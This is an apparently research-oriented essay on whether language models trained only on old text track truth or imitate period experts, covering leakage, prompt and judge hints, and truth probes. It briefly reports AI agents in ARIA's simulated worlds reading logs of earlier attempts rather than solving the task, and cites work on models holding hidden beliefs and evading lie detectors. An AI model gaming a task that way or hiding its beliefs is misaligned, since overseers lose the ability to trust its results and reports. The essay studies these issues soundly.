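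Comparing a model's scores before and after its cutoff isn't enough to establish leakage. Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models only on forecasting questions that resolved after their training had ended, so the models could not have memorised any of the answers. Four still did better on the older questions, a pattern that auditors usually take for leakage. Models legitimately know more about the period near their cutoff, and their knowledge then becomes outdated.

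Zhang and Stadie instead recommend comparing a model with a similar one known to be clean. They tested their method on pairs of models in which they had deliberately contaminated one, and it detected the planted leaks and found none in the clean models. For overturned beliefs, researchers could train two small models on the same old text, add a few sentences about moving continents to one model's training text, and measure how far its answers shift. At around $100 a model, they could afford to repeat this for many items. However, a larger model might learn more from the same few sentences.

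## What period-restricted models say about theories later overturned

In February 2026, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis proposed a test for AI at a summit in New Delhi. Developers would train a system only on knowledge available by 1911 and see whether it could find general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* quotes Hassabis as saying that success would amount to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the full range of human mental abilities. Levine and colleagues say that models like talkie could help answer the same question, but they have not reported an attempt.

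Hassabis proposed this as a test of general intelligence, but it is also an extreme test of whether a model tracks the truth. Nearly all physicists in 1911 accepted Newton's law of gravity, so a model that only reproduced their beliefs would accept it too. Two similar but smaller experiments have used physics from before 1900 and astronomy from before Copernicus.

### GPT-1900

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained GPT-1900 (also called Machina Mirabilis) in 2026 on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. The model has 3.3 billion parameters. To see whether it could arrive at quantum mechanics and relativity, Hla wrote prompts about four subjects on which physicists changed their minds soon after 1900.

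| Subject of the prompt | Usual view before 1900 | Later view |
|---|---|---|
| Blackbody radiation, the glow of hot objects | Matter can give off energy in any amount | Energy comes in fixed amounts |
| Photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal | Light is a continuous wave | Light delivers its energy in packets |
| Relativity | Light travels through an ether, and time is the same for everyone | Light needs no ether, and time depends on the observer's motion |
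| Gravity | Masses pull on each other across space | Masses curve space and time |

Before any modern input, the model favoured the classical concepts in the middle column. More training on physics texts of the period seemed to strengthen this preference. A model that simulates physicists should behave this way, because those texts contain more examples of physicists explaining things with waves and the ether. But the texts also contain more of the observations that were hard to explain with classical physics, so a model that was good at tracking the truth might have moved away from the classical concepts.

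GPT-1900 gave better answers after Hla trained it further with a modern model as judge and used prompts that listed the suspect assumptions. Zhang Jiaxin (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, a Chinese newspaper's account of a *Nature* feature, reports that in one answer on the photoelectric effect, the model proposed that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of 1905. But it failed on most attempts, and it usually repeated the phrases of old physics without grasping how the phenomena were connected. Hla also doubted that the partial successes came from real reasoning.

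The modern judge could have supplied much of what the model seemed to discover. If the model writes 16 answers to a prompt and the judge picks the one that happens to mention pulses of light, that choice can give the model up to four bits of the judge's knowledge. Training involves thousands of such choices.

The prompts also revealed much of the answer. To find special relativity, a physicist had to question the assumption that time is the same for everyone, which almost nobody had done. A model doesn't have to take that step if its prompt lists the assumption as suspect. Hla also gave the model the thought experiment from which Einstein developed general relativity, in which a person in a closed lift can't tell whether gravity or acceleration is pressing their feet to the floor.

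GPT-1900's failures are even harder to interpret because the model is weak. *A Language Model from 1913* reports that GPT-1900's base version scored 37% on the easy ARC science questions, 24% on the hard ones and 32% on HellaSwag. Guessing would score about 25% on each.

### Astronomy without a moving Earth

De Bernardis (2026), in *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models*, tested a much older belief, that the heavens turn around a stationary Earth. There are too few English translations of ancient and medieval works to train a language model on. De Bernardis therefore started with 2,851 general works from Project Gutenberg, some of them fairly recent, and used a program to delete passages about Copernicus, Galileo, the Earth's orbit and related subjects. De Bernardis trained a model with 110 million parameters on the remaining text to teach it English, then trained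 a copy further on astronomy from before Copernicus, including Ptolemy's *Almagest* and Aristotle's *De Caelo*.

Both versions completed each of 112 unfinished sentences 15 times. One sentence began "Concerning the seeming retrogression of the planets, it must be said that". A modern model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then labelled the 1,680 completions from each version.

| Label | Before astronomy training | After astronomy training |
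|---|---|---|
| Mentions the Earth moving | 8.3% | 5.7% |
| Clearly states that the Earth moves | 4.2% | 3.3% |
| Favours a stationary or central Earth | 3.3% | 1.9% |
| Discusses astronomy without a clear position | 41% | 55% |

After exposure to Ptolemy and Aristotle, the model's completions became vaguer, and the share with phrases such as "it seems" or "according to" rose from 12% to 20%. The model did not start to firmly assert that the Earth is stationary. Clear statements that the Earth moves became less common, but the drop was small enough to be chance.

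De Bernardis suggests that, if the filter worked, the statements about a moving Earth came from recombining patterns in the remaining text. One completion contained the claim that the whole Earth turns on its axis, but this came just after a claim that Saturn retires to the north when in Leo. The judge rated about 94% of completions as only partly coherent and none as fully coherent. A model that combines astronomical words almost at random would probably produce some sentences about a moving Earth.

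The wording of the prompts mattered more than the astronomy training. Before that training, 27% of completions to question prompts mentioned the Earth moving, compared with less than 4% for every other type of prompt. Questions produced about four-fifths of these mentions in both versions of the model.

The model may also have found the idea in its training text rather than by recombination. Ptolemy and Aristotle both discuss and reject the possibility that the Earth moves, so the model may have learned it from them unless the filter removed those passages. The filter may also have missed some modern astronomy in the novels and histories. De Bernardis takes the low rate of heliocentric completions as a sign that the filter was generally effective, but the model rarely writes coherent astronomy, so it would rarely repeat leaked astronomy even if the filter had missed some.

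It is also unclear what a truth-tracker should have believed. Copernicus's system did not predict the planets' positions much better than Ptolemy's, and much of the best evidence against Ptolemy came from the telescope, only after 1609. Given the texts used here, a capable truth-tracker might reasonably have favoured a stationary Earth.

### Changing a model's style and changing its verdict

In the second phase, De Bernardis fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a modern model, on the same old astronomy. Qwen had already learned that the Earth orbits the Sun, so this phase could not test discovery. De Bernardis used it to separate the tuning's possible effect on the style of explanation, such as whether an answer used celestial spheres or orbits, from its possible effect on the answer's position on whether the Earth moves.

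| Share of answers | Original Qwen | After 1,000 steps of tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Premodern explanation | 31% | 65% |
| Stationary or central Earth | 8% | 16% |
| Moving Earth | 21% | 3% |
| Stationary or central Earth, among premodern explanations | 24% | 24% |
| Moving Earth, among premodern explanations | 13% | 2% |

Almost all the answers that favoured a stationary or central Earth used premodern explanations. Their share is therefore roughly

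*P*(stationary) = *P*(premodern) × *P*(stationary given premodern).

If tuning had raised only the share of premodern explanations, from 31% to 65%, this formula would predict 0.65 × 0.24, or about 16%, which is what De Bernardis observed. Comparing answers to the same prompts gives a similar result, with 25% changing from a modern style to a premodern one after tuning and only 3% changing from a moving Earth to a stationary one.

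The tuning changed more than style, however. Among the premodern explanations, the share in which the Earth moves fell from 13% to 2%, and most of the difference went to answers that took no position. De Bernardis repeated the analysis with stricter definitions and again found that the tuning hardly changed the share of premodern answers that favoured a stationary Earth.

GPT-1900's preference for classical concepts might also be partly stylistic. A model can write about light in terms of waves and ether because nineteenth-century physics books did, without stating definitely whether light comes in packets. A test should therefore ask for a definite answer or a predicted measurement, and score that instead of the vocabulary.

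### What researchers have tested on newer models

GPT-1900 is no longer the strongest period-restricted model, but most tests of the newer ones have not been about overturned theories. The developers of TypewriterLM tested its cutoff and its general ability. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) also tests the cutoff of its model, a model of classical Chinese. It reports that, relative to modern models, the model assigned lower probability to descriptions of later years, but so did other models of old text whose training data did not stop in 1840. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) discusses using talkie as a conversation partner from a century ago in research on human behaviour.

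*Chronologic* (2026) tests how well language models, including talkie, represent the past. The best recent reasoning models scored above 90% on filling in missing text and on factual knowledge, while talkie seemed to do poorly on the more complex fill-in questions even after it was trained to follow instructions. Talkie did better at writing passages that might have appeared in a given historical setting, and beat GPT-4o on that task. It was only modestly good at matching the style of a particular decade, and tended to sound too modern for the nineteenth century, probably because more of its training text comes from later decades.

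None of these tests compares a model's answers on overturned beliefs with its answers on matched beliefs that were upheld. Researchers could run such a test on Talkie using continental drift, but Talkie has difficulty with fill-in questions, so they would first need to check that it can follow the task.

### What a failure could mean

A period-restricted model may support a theory that was later overturned because it is simulating the experts of its time, because it is unable to draw the right conclusion from the evidence, or because its training text contains too little evidence against the theory.

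Historians can check whether a model lacked the evidence against a theory. For the photoelectric effect, Philipp Lenard showed in 1902 that brighter light does not give the ejected electrons more energy, which was very hard to explain if light was a continuous wave. GPT-1900's training text ended before then, so its answers favoring the wave theory were reasonable unless the prompt supplied Lenard's result.

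Evidence may also exist in a language that makes up little of the model's training data. *Henri Poincare Saint Louis Lecture of 1904* (2026) describes how short German-language publications, including a February 1905 review by Richard Gans, restated the central elements of the Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz's theory before Einstein submitted his 1905 paper. Lorentz's theory anticipated much of the mathematics of special relativity. A model trained mainly on English, as talkie was, could miss this discussion even though Lorentz's own 1904 paper appeared in English.

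To measure ability separately, researchers need problems that the model can't solve by remembering what experts wrote. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Dong Zhang, 2026) has models infer the rules of an unfamiliar physics, state them formally, make predictions and review the results. ARIA (2026), a British government agency that funds research, has AI agents investigate simulated worlds whose rules are hidden. Both tests are for modern models, but a simpler version could suit talkie.

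Levine and colleagues' modern twin of talkie is less useful for this purpose. Its training data covers the later acceptance of continental drift, so it can't show whether a model of talkie's size can infer drift from the evidence available in 1930.

A better control would move the same evidence to an imaginary planet. Researchers could describe two continents there with matching coastlines, fossils and rocks, and with traces of ice in what are now deserts. The description would also say that the continents float on denser material and can't sink. No expert has written about this planet, so there is no consensus for the model to imitate. Researchers would also add the same evidence to a prompt about Africa and South America, to see whether it changes the model's answer about the Earth.

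| Reason for the failure | Imaginary planet | Earth, with the evidence in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation of experts | Infers that the continents moved | Still says that they are fixed |
| Too little ability | Makes no such inference | Still says that they are fixed |
| Too little evidence in the training text | Infers that the continents moved | Changes its answer |

The prompt about the Earth should contain only evidence that geologists of 1930 knew and still found unconvincing. Evidence they didn't have, such as the age of the Atlantic floor, might have changed their minds, so it might also change the answer of a model that simulates them well.

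Researchers can also test directly for simulation by training pairs of small models on the same measurements while varying how many authors endorse the mistaken theory. A simulator's answers should follow the number of endorsements. A truth-tracker's answers should also depend on that number, but much less when the measurements are available. Krestnikov's experiments with coherent falsehoods included no such measurements.

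### What a success could mean

If a model rejects an overturned theory, it may be tracking truth, repeating leaked text, or using hints from the prompt or the judge. ARIA found that AI agents use whatever information they can reach. In early runs of its simulated worlds, some agents had access to logs from previous attempts and tried to read them instead of working out the rules from new evidence.

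Researchers could retrain the model without the evidence that the theory was wrong. For continental drift, they would remove reports of matching fossils and ancient ice from the pre-1931 training text and leave everything else in place. If the model had inferred drift from those reports, the retrained model should no longer give that answer, but if it had learned drift from a modern textbook included by mistake, the answer should remain. They could also question the original model without hints and before any training with a judge.

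| Source of the right answer | After removing the contrary evidence | Without hints or a modern judge |
|---|---|---|
| Truth-tracking | Model returns to the consensus | Right answer remains |
| Leakage | Right answer remains | Right answer remains |
| Hints from the prompt or judge | Right answer remains | Model returns to the consensus |

GPT-1900 fits the last row best, because it favoured classical concepts until Hla added the judge and the suspect assumptions. Nobody has retrained it without the contrary evidence, but hints are the simplest explanation for its partial successes.

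A period-restricted model may answer badly before it has learned to follow instructions, which would make a model that tracks truth look like one that depends on hints. For this training, developers could use a period-restricted judge instead of a modern one, as Levine and colleagues hope to do with future versions of talkie. They could also take the training answers from old passages, as TypewriterLM's developers did.

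Researchers could test how much the judge influences GPT-1900's answers by training two copies of the model, one with a judge that rewards quantum explanations and one with a judge that rewards a false alternative from the same period. If both copies learned to give the answers their judges rewarded, the answers probably came from the judges. If only the copy with the quantum judge did, the evidence in the old text probably helped.

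Prompts that list suspect assumptions need a similar control, with some sound assumptions in the list. A prompt could present both the conservation of energy and the continuity of energy as suspect. Radioactivity, discovered in 1896, seemed to release energy from nowhere, but physicists were right to keep the conservation principle. If a model rejected both assumptions, it would be following the prompt. Rejecting only continuity would show some ability to distinguish sound assumptions from false ones.

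### Doubting an old theory and inventing a new one

Hassabis and Hla both asked a model to produce a theory that nobody had thought of. Truth-tracking requires less, because a model can identify a theory as probably wrong without producing a replacement.

In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) follows Einstein in describing a discovery as a jump from experience to a set of axioms, after which the scientist deduces consequences and checks them. The jump requires *abduction*, proposing a new explanation for what has been observed. Einstein had very few observations that conflicted with Newton's theory, so general relativity could not have come from finding a pattern in a large body of data. Zahavy accepts that a current language model could plausibly do the deductions if given Einstein's assumptions, but argues that such models are structurally incapable of coming up with those assumptions.

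Zhang Jiaxin describes an experiment in which Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and colleagues gave a model many simulated planetary systems that obeyed Newton's laws. The model learned something about the systems' motion but didn't find the one law behind it, and produced a different wrong law of gravity for each system.

"Incapable" is probably too strong. In May 2026, an AI system disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. Mullainathan regards this as a real conceptual advance because the system introduced small new abstractions, although it drew on ideas already in the mathematical literature. Whichever view is right, a period-restricted model's failure to invent relativity would not show whether the model tracks truth, since nearly every physicist of 1911 also failed to invent it.

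Suppose a capable truth-tracker would find general relativity once in 100 attempts, and a simulator once in a million. A success would multiply the odds that the model is a truth-tracker by 10,000, while a failure would multiply them by 0.99. Twenty failures on independent inventions of this difficulty would reduce the odds by less than a fifth. In the earlier example, which used 20 questions about whether a consensus was right, each wrong answer multiplied the odds by 0.32, so 20 wrong answers would reduce them by a factor of about 10 billion.

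If a model invented a later theory without leakage or hints, the result would be convincing even without upheld beliefs as controls, because being contrarian isn't enough to derive something like the equations of general relativity.

A model can doubt a theory without being able to invent its replacement, as the history of the ether illustrates. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tested whether the Earth's motion through the ether affected the speed of light, and found no effect of the expected size. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts that many physicists, including Michelson, went on believing in the ether. Lorentz proposed that objects moving through it shrink in the direction of travel, just enough to hide the effect. A model with a cutoff in 1899 that gave the ether a probability of 60% would have assigned it a lower probability than most physicists would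 have, even if the model could not formulate relativity.

Asking whether an accepted theory is true also requires less hindsight than asking for the theory that replaced it. Pavel Panchekha, a computer scientist, argues that for discoveries such as special relativity, scientists of the time could not have written a prompt that would lead a language model to the answer. To ask for the theory, they would have needed to know which assumptions to question. But any physicist of 1899 could have asked whether the ether exists, and many did ask what would happen if someone repeated Michelson and Morley's experiment with better instruments.

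Hassabis's cutoff of 1911 would work for such a question too. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's law predicts, and many accepted Hugo von Seeliger's 1906 explanation that dust near the Sun was responsible. Researchers could ask a model with that cutoff how likely it is that unseen matter accounts for the whole difference. Even a good truth-tracker should be less confident than the astronomers were without rejecting their explanation, because the evidence against dust was still thin and an unseen planet, Neptune, had explained a similar anomaly in Uranus's orbit.

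## Reading internal truth signals on outdated beliefs

A model with a training cutoff in 1899 might write that light travels through an ether even if it internally represented the ether as unlikely to exist. Pre-training rewards it for predicting what physicists of the period wrote. It could therefore use the evidence against the ether to predict experimental results and still reproduce the physicists' opinions wherever the text calls for them. Its answers would look like a simulator's, so researchers would have to examine its internal activity to tell the difference.

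Period-restricted models may also encode more than their written answers show. In *Chronologic*, models trained only on historical text did best when researchers compared the probabilities the models gave to candidate answers, but overall they could not compete with commercial models at writing their own answers.

A mismatch between a model's internal activity and its answers doesn't always mean the model is hiding knowledge. Early studies found that truth probes were often more accurate than the models' own answers, and some researchers concluded that the models were lying. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) found that in many cases the probes did better because they gave more sensible probabilities on questions where the model was unsure, not because they uncovered confident right answers that the model was withholding.

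### How a linear truth probe works

As a network processes a sentence, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. To build a truth probe, researchers run many statements with known truth values through the network and record the activations at the end of each statement. They then look for a direction in those numbers along which true statements differ from false ones. For a new statement with activations **x**, the probe's output is

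*p*(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(**θ**·**x** + *b*)).

Here **θ** is a list of weights, one for each activation. The product **θ**·**x** is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight, and *b* sets the threshold between true and false. Fitting **θ** and *b* doesn't change the network.

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) calculated **θ** simply, as the average activations for true statements minus the average for false ones. They used Meta's LLaMA models and plain statements about the locations of cities, the sizes of numbers and the meanings of Spanish words. In the larger models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers classified more than 95% of the Spanish translations correctly, even though the two subjects have little in common except that their statements can be true or false.

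Probes trained to tell likely text from unlikely text did much worse, scoring below chance on some sets of statements. The truth probes were therefore detecting more than plausible wording. Marks and Tegmark also added the truth direction to a model's activations as it processed false Spanish translations. In one 13-billion-parameter model, this moved the true-or-false output 85% of the way from its usual response to a false statement to its usual response to a true one. The model seems to use this direction when it classifies a statement as true or false.

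Other probes have failed on simple negations. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) trained probes on several subjects and tested them on scientific facts. The probes were right about 82% of the time on ordinary statements but only about 40% of the time on negated ones such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". They had learned a feature that correlated with truth only in sentences without a negation.

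Adding negated sentences to the training set can reduce that problem, but it can't separate truth from consensus. Levinstein and Herrmann note that a probe could score just as well on simple facts by detecting other properties, including "commonly believed" and "accepted by the scientific community". Marks and Tegmark used only uncontroversial statements, and they acknowledge that their work has the same limitation. If the researchers' labels contained an error that experts shared, a probe for consensus would score higher than a probe for truth, just as the human simulator outscored the direct translator in the SmartVault.

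A probe can also produce right answers that the model itself doesn't use. Levinstein and Herrmann compare this to someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts depend entirely on the uncle, but they aren't his opinions. A probe trained on overturned beliefs with today's answers as labels could work the same way. It might find traces of old controversies in the activations and learn to mark controversial claims as false, even if the network treated them all as true.

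### Burns's argument and the reply

One way to avoid copying human errors is to train a probe without labels. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Collin Burns and colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search, which relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. They answer each question both "Yes" and "No", and the probe gives the two versions the probabilities *p*⁺ and *p*⁻. Training then minimises

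(*p*⁺ + *p*⁻ − 1)² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

The first term is smallest when the probabilities add up to 1. The second term rules out the trivial solution of giving every answer a probability of one half. The formula does not depend on what people believe.

Burns recognised that such a probe might still find human belief, because representing what people would say is true helps a model predict human text. Burns suspected that the models of 2022 represented nothing more, but a much more capable model might also represent its own view. Burns argued that such a model would consistently represent only a few truth-like features, because predicting most text does not require information such as whether Bill Gates would accept a claim. Researchers could then list all the features that pass the consistency test and look for the model's own view among them. Even with 1,024 candidates, identifying the right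 one would take only 10 bits of information.

Burns suggested identifying the feature for the model's own view by using questions that no human can answer. The feature for human opinion should give a probability near 50% on these, while the feature for the model's own view should give one near 0% or 100%. That test wouldn't work on an overturned belief, because the experts were confident too, so both features would give firm but conflicting answers. But historians know which answer was right, so overturned beliefs could still help identify the model's own view.

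Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) replied in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that consistency hardly narrows the search. A probe could track any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains an even number of letters. If the probe gives "Yes" a probability of 1 and "No" a probability of 0 whenever the question has the property, and the reverse whenever it doesn't, both terms of the formula are zero. A probe for an irrelevant property can therefore score as well as a perfect probe for truth. Which probe training finds depends on which property is most prominent in the activations.

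Farquhar and colleagues demonstrated this on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, using positive and negative film reviews. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Methods that don't use labels had classified the original reviews well, but their accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing. Many of the probes had learned to detect the added word rather than the sentiment.

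Another of their experiments is closer to the problem of expert consensus. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews with whom everyone agrees, then gave her opinion of a review. The researchers had chosen her opinion at random, but the probes predicted it instead of whether the review was positive. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes may only have detected whether two words in the prompt matched. In a further experiment, Alice stated no opinion on the final example, but the prompt explained that she always gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Nearly half of the contrast-consistent probes predicted the wrong answers she would give.

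They also doubt that a model has only a few truth-like features. To predict text from the internet, a model needs some grasp of what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and the beliefs it attributes to any of them can be as consistent as the truth. Burns's suggestion that a model could represent its own view separately may still be right, but researchers need a way to recognise that view other than its consistency.

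### Historical characters inside a modern model

In the most relevant experiment so far, in June 2026, Sturgeon and colleagues tested what happens to a truth probe's output when a modern model plays someone with outdated beliefs. They had models imitate ten historical figures, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and Niccolò Machiavelli, and five general types, such as a Victorian spiritualist and a 1930s radio engineer.

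For each character, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 120 false statements that people of the era believed, such as the claim that a luminiferous ether transmits light. It also wrote 120 false statements on similar topics that they would have rejected. Comparing the two sets isolates the effect of the character's beliefs, since all the statements are false by today's standards. But a modern model's judgement of what people believed is less reliable than the textbooks and reviews that historians would use.

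Sturgeon and colleagues induced each character in four ways:

- a prompt that described the character's identity, period and manner of speaking;
- up to 32 biographical questions and answers in the prompt, without the character's name;
- fine-tuning on 300 answers written in character;
- character training, a longer process in which the model learned to prefer answers that fitted a written description of the character, then learned from descriptions it had written of itself in that role.

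They trained the truth probe on 800 true and 800 false statements from Marks and Tegmark's collection. For models whose weights had changed, they trained a new probe on the same statements. They then set the scale so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1.

After fine-tuning to imitate the character, Llama 3.3 70B identified itself as the character in 98% of its answers to questions about who it was. Yet the era's false beliefs moved only 0.05 towards the true end of the scale, whereas character training moved them 0.124. The paper also reports this shift relative to the matched false statements, as 0.124 at one layer of the network and 0.201 at a deeper one, so its exact size depends on the layer.

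The researchers tested whether the model would stand by a false belief by writing the belief as the model's own reply and then asking, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." They also asked questions whose answers depended on the belief. For comparison, they tested a model trained on bad medical advice. Such training can make a model behave harmfully on unrelated subjects.

| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Shift towards "true" | Belief defended | Later answers consistent with the belief |
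|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | 0.124 | 62% | 70% |
| Bad medical advice | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row covers other falsehoods. Its shift was measured only on statements that deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible, while its percentages also include falsehoods on other subjects. Still, the row shows that training can move the signal much further than role-play does.

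Role-play did have a consistent effect on the probe's raw scores. When a prompt described the character, scores fell for every kind of statement, but by less for false beliefs of the era (0.91) than for the matched falsehoods (1.88). Much of this difference may not depend on the particular character. The difference between the two sets was 0.88 with biographical facts in the prompt, 0.67 with facts about the wrong people, and 0.33 with neutral encyclopedia facts.

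The internal signal can be less stable in ordinary conversation. *Not One Belief* (2026) trained a probe on a model's first answers to factual questions, then applied it unchanged after the user's next message. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output changed with the answer the model settled on. A user's objection may therefore affect a model differently from an instruction to play a role.

Sturgeon and colleagues also trained a separate probe to distinguish the era's false beliefs from falsehoods that people rejected at the time, and the probe was right 95% of the time. Its direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction, so a statement's position along one indicates almost nothing about its position along the other. This gives Burns's argument some support, since a modern model seems to represent what people of an era believed separately from what it treats as true. However,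 the era probe was trained on labels and could have relied partly on topic or wording.

None of these results shows whether Llama tracks truth or simulates today's experts. Its training text covers the experiments that led physicists to give up the ether, so a model that tracks truth and one that simulates modern physicists should both represent the ether as false, even while playing Darwin. The probe can't separate the two because it was trained on statements where truth and modern consensus agree. The challenge to the model's claims also appealed to expert opinion, so a model that backed down might have been following the evidence or deferring to the experts. The study does show that a modern model can repeat an old belief fluently while its internal signal for "true" stays close to the modern view.

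### The missing experiment

A period-restricted model can't get the right answer from modern consensus unless later text has leaked into its training data. No published study appears to have trained a truth probe on such a model. *A Language Model from 1913* reports tests only of the probabilities TypewriterLM gave to text and the answers it wrote. *Lüshi-1840* calls its method probing, but the method measures how improbable histories of different years are under the model, not which claims about those years the model treats as true.

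The experiment would start with statements that experts accepted or rejected both in 1930 and today, such as "The heart pumps blood" and "Iron is lighter than water". Existing collections would need editing because they include modern companies and cities that have since changed country, such as Lahore, which was in India in 1930. Researchers should also include a negated form of each statement, along with popular errors that experts had already rejected by 1930, such as the belief that toads cause warts. A probe that followed popular opinion would label these errors true, so training would favour a direction that follows either the truth or expert consensus.

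Researchers would choose the layer and settings using other statements of this kind, and only then apply the probe to overturned and upheld beliefs. Truth and consensus agree on every training statement, so the labels would not indicate which one the probe should follow.

A simple calculation shows what would decide between them. Suppose the activations contain one direction, **t**, for truth and another, **c**, for expert consensus. Let *T* be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let *C* be 1 or −1 depending on whether experts accept it. The relevant part of the activations is then *T***t** + *C***c**. On the training statements *T* and *C* are always equal, so the average for true statements minus the average for false ones is 2(**t** + **c**). For an overturned belief, *T* = −1 and *C* = 1, so the probe's score is

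2(**t** + **c**)·(**c** − **t**) = 2(|**c**|² − |**t**|²).

The score is positive, meaning "true", if the consensus signal is stronger, and negative if the truth signal is stronger. A probe trained with labels therefore has much the same weakness that Farquhar and colleagues found in probes trained without them. If such a probe marks overturned beliefs as true, the model may still contain a weaker signal for the truth.

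There is some reason to expect internal truth signals to follow consensus more than truth. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) proposes that truth directions form because true statements tend to appear next to other true statements. In its toy setup, each training example contains two claims that are usually either both correct or both randomly corrupted, so a model can predict the second claim better if it infers from the first whether the example is reliable. But in texts from 1930, careful authors who were right about the density of rock were often wrong about continental drift. A model that learned to recognise careful authors would probably give both claims the same internal truth signal.

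### What each hypothesis predicts

The comparison needs both the model's stated answers and the probe's output. In the table, "undecided" means a score well below those of established facts but not clearly in the false region.

| Kind of model | Stated answer on overturned beliefs | Probe on overturned beliefs | Probe on upheld beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator of experts | Accepts | True | True |
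| Truth-tracker | Rejects or doubts | False or undecided | True |
| States the consensus but represents the truth | Accepts | False or undecided | True |
| Distrusts every disputed claim | Rejects | False | False |

Researchers can't detect the case in the third row from the model's answers alone. They could calculate *D* from the probe's verdicts and compare it with the *D* from the model's answers. A *D* near zero for the answers and clearly above zero for the probe would suggest that the model represents more of the truth than it states. Better calibration alone shouldn't produce this pattern, because it would lower the probe's confidence in both overturned and upheld beliefs.

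The two sets of beliefs would still have to match in how many experts dissented, because a simulator might represent that share internally.

A probe that can output only "true" or "false" may also misclassify statements the model is uncertain about. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that common linear probes don't find reliable directions for truth, and adds a category for statements that a model has too little support to accept or reject. A truth-tracker in 1930 might well have put the claim that continents are fixed in that category. It should also have included many claims that only later evidence could settle, such as that genes are made of DNA.

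### Other explanations for a positive result

A truth probe could separate overturned from upheld beliefs by their vocabulary, for example if more of the overturned ones came from geology. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) shows that simple associations between words can carry historical information. It tested GloVe, an older method that gives each word a fixed list of numbers based on the words that appear near it. These numbers accounted for half the variation in when historical figures died, but almost entirely because they separated broad eras. Within a single century, they ordered people's deaths hardly better than chance. Researchers should train the same kind of truth probe on GloVe-style numbers computed from the old text and check that this second probe does worse.

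Comparing talkie with its modern twin provides a check on the method. If a probe trained on the same statements marks overturned beliefs as true in talkie but false in the twin, the method can detect the difference in knowledge between the models. If it marks them as true in both, it is probably picking up something other than truth, and its output for talkie would mean little.

Leakage would be especially hard to distinguish from a hidden truth signal. A few pages from a 1970 textbook might give a model some internal record that the continents moved without changing what it writes. Researchers could again use the human chromosome count as a check. Experts in 1930 put it at 48, so if the probe scored the true count of 46 well above false ones such as 44 and 50, later text had probably leaked into the training data.

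A negative result would also be hard to interpret because a probe that works on simple facts could miss a real difference between what a period-restricted model represents and what it states. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested lie detectors on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs, which appeared in their written reasoning. Detectors based on activations had worked better in more capable models when a prompt told the models to lie, but all of them did much worse on the trained models.

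If the probe did find such a difference, researchers could test whether the model uses the signal. They could push talkie's activations towards "true" while it processes the claim that Africa and South America were once joined, as Marks and Tegmark did with statements about Spanish words, and then ask how old the Atlantic floor is. If the signal affects how talkie reasons about the Earth, it should give a younger age. If only its verdict on the claim changed, the probe would have found a signal for which statements to endorse, which a model simulating experts would also need.
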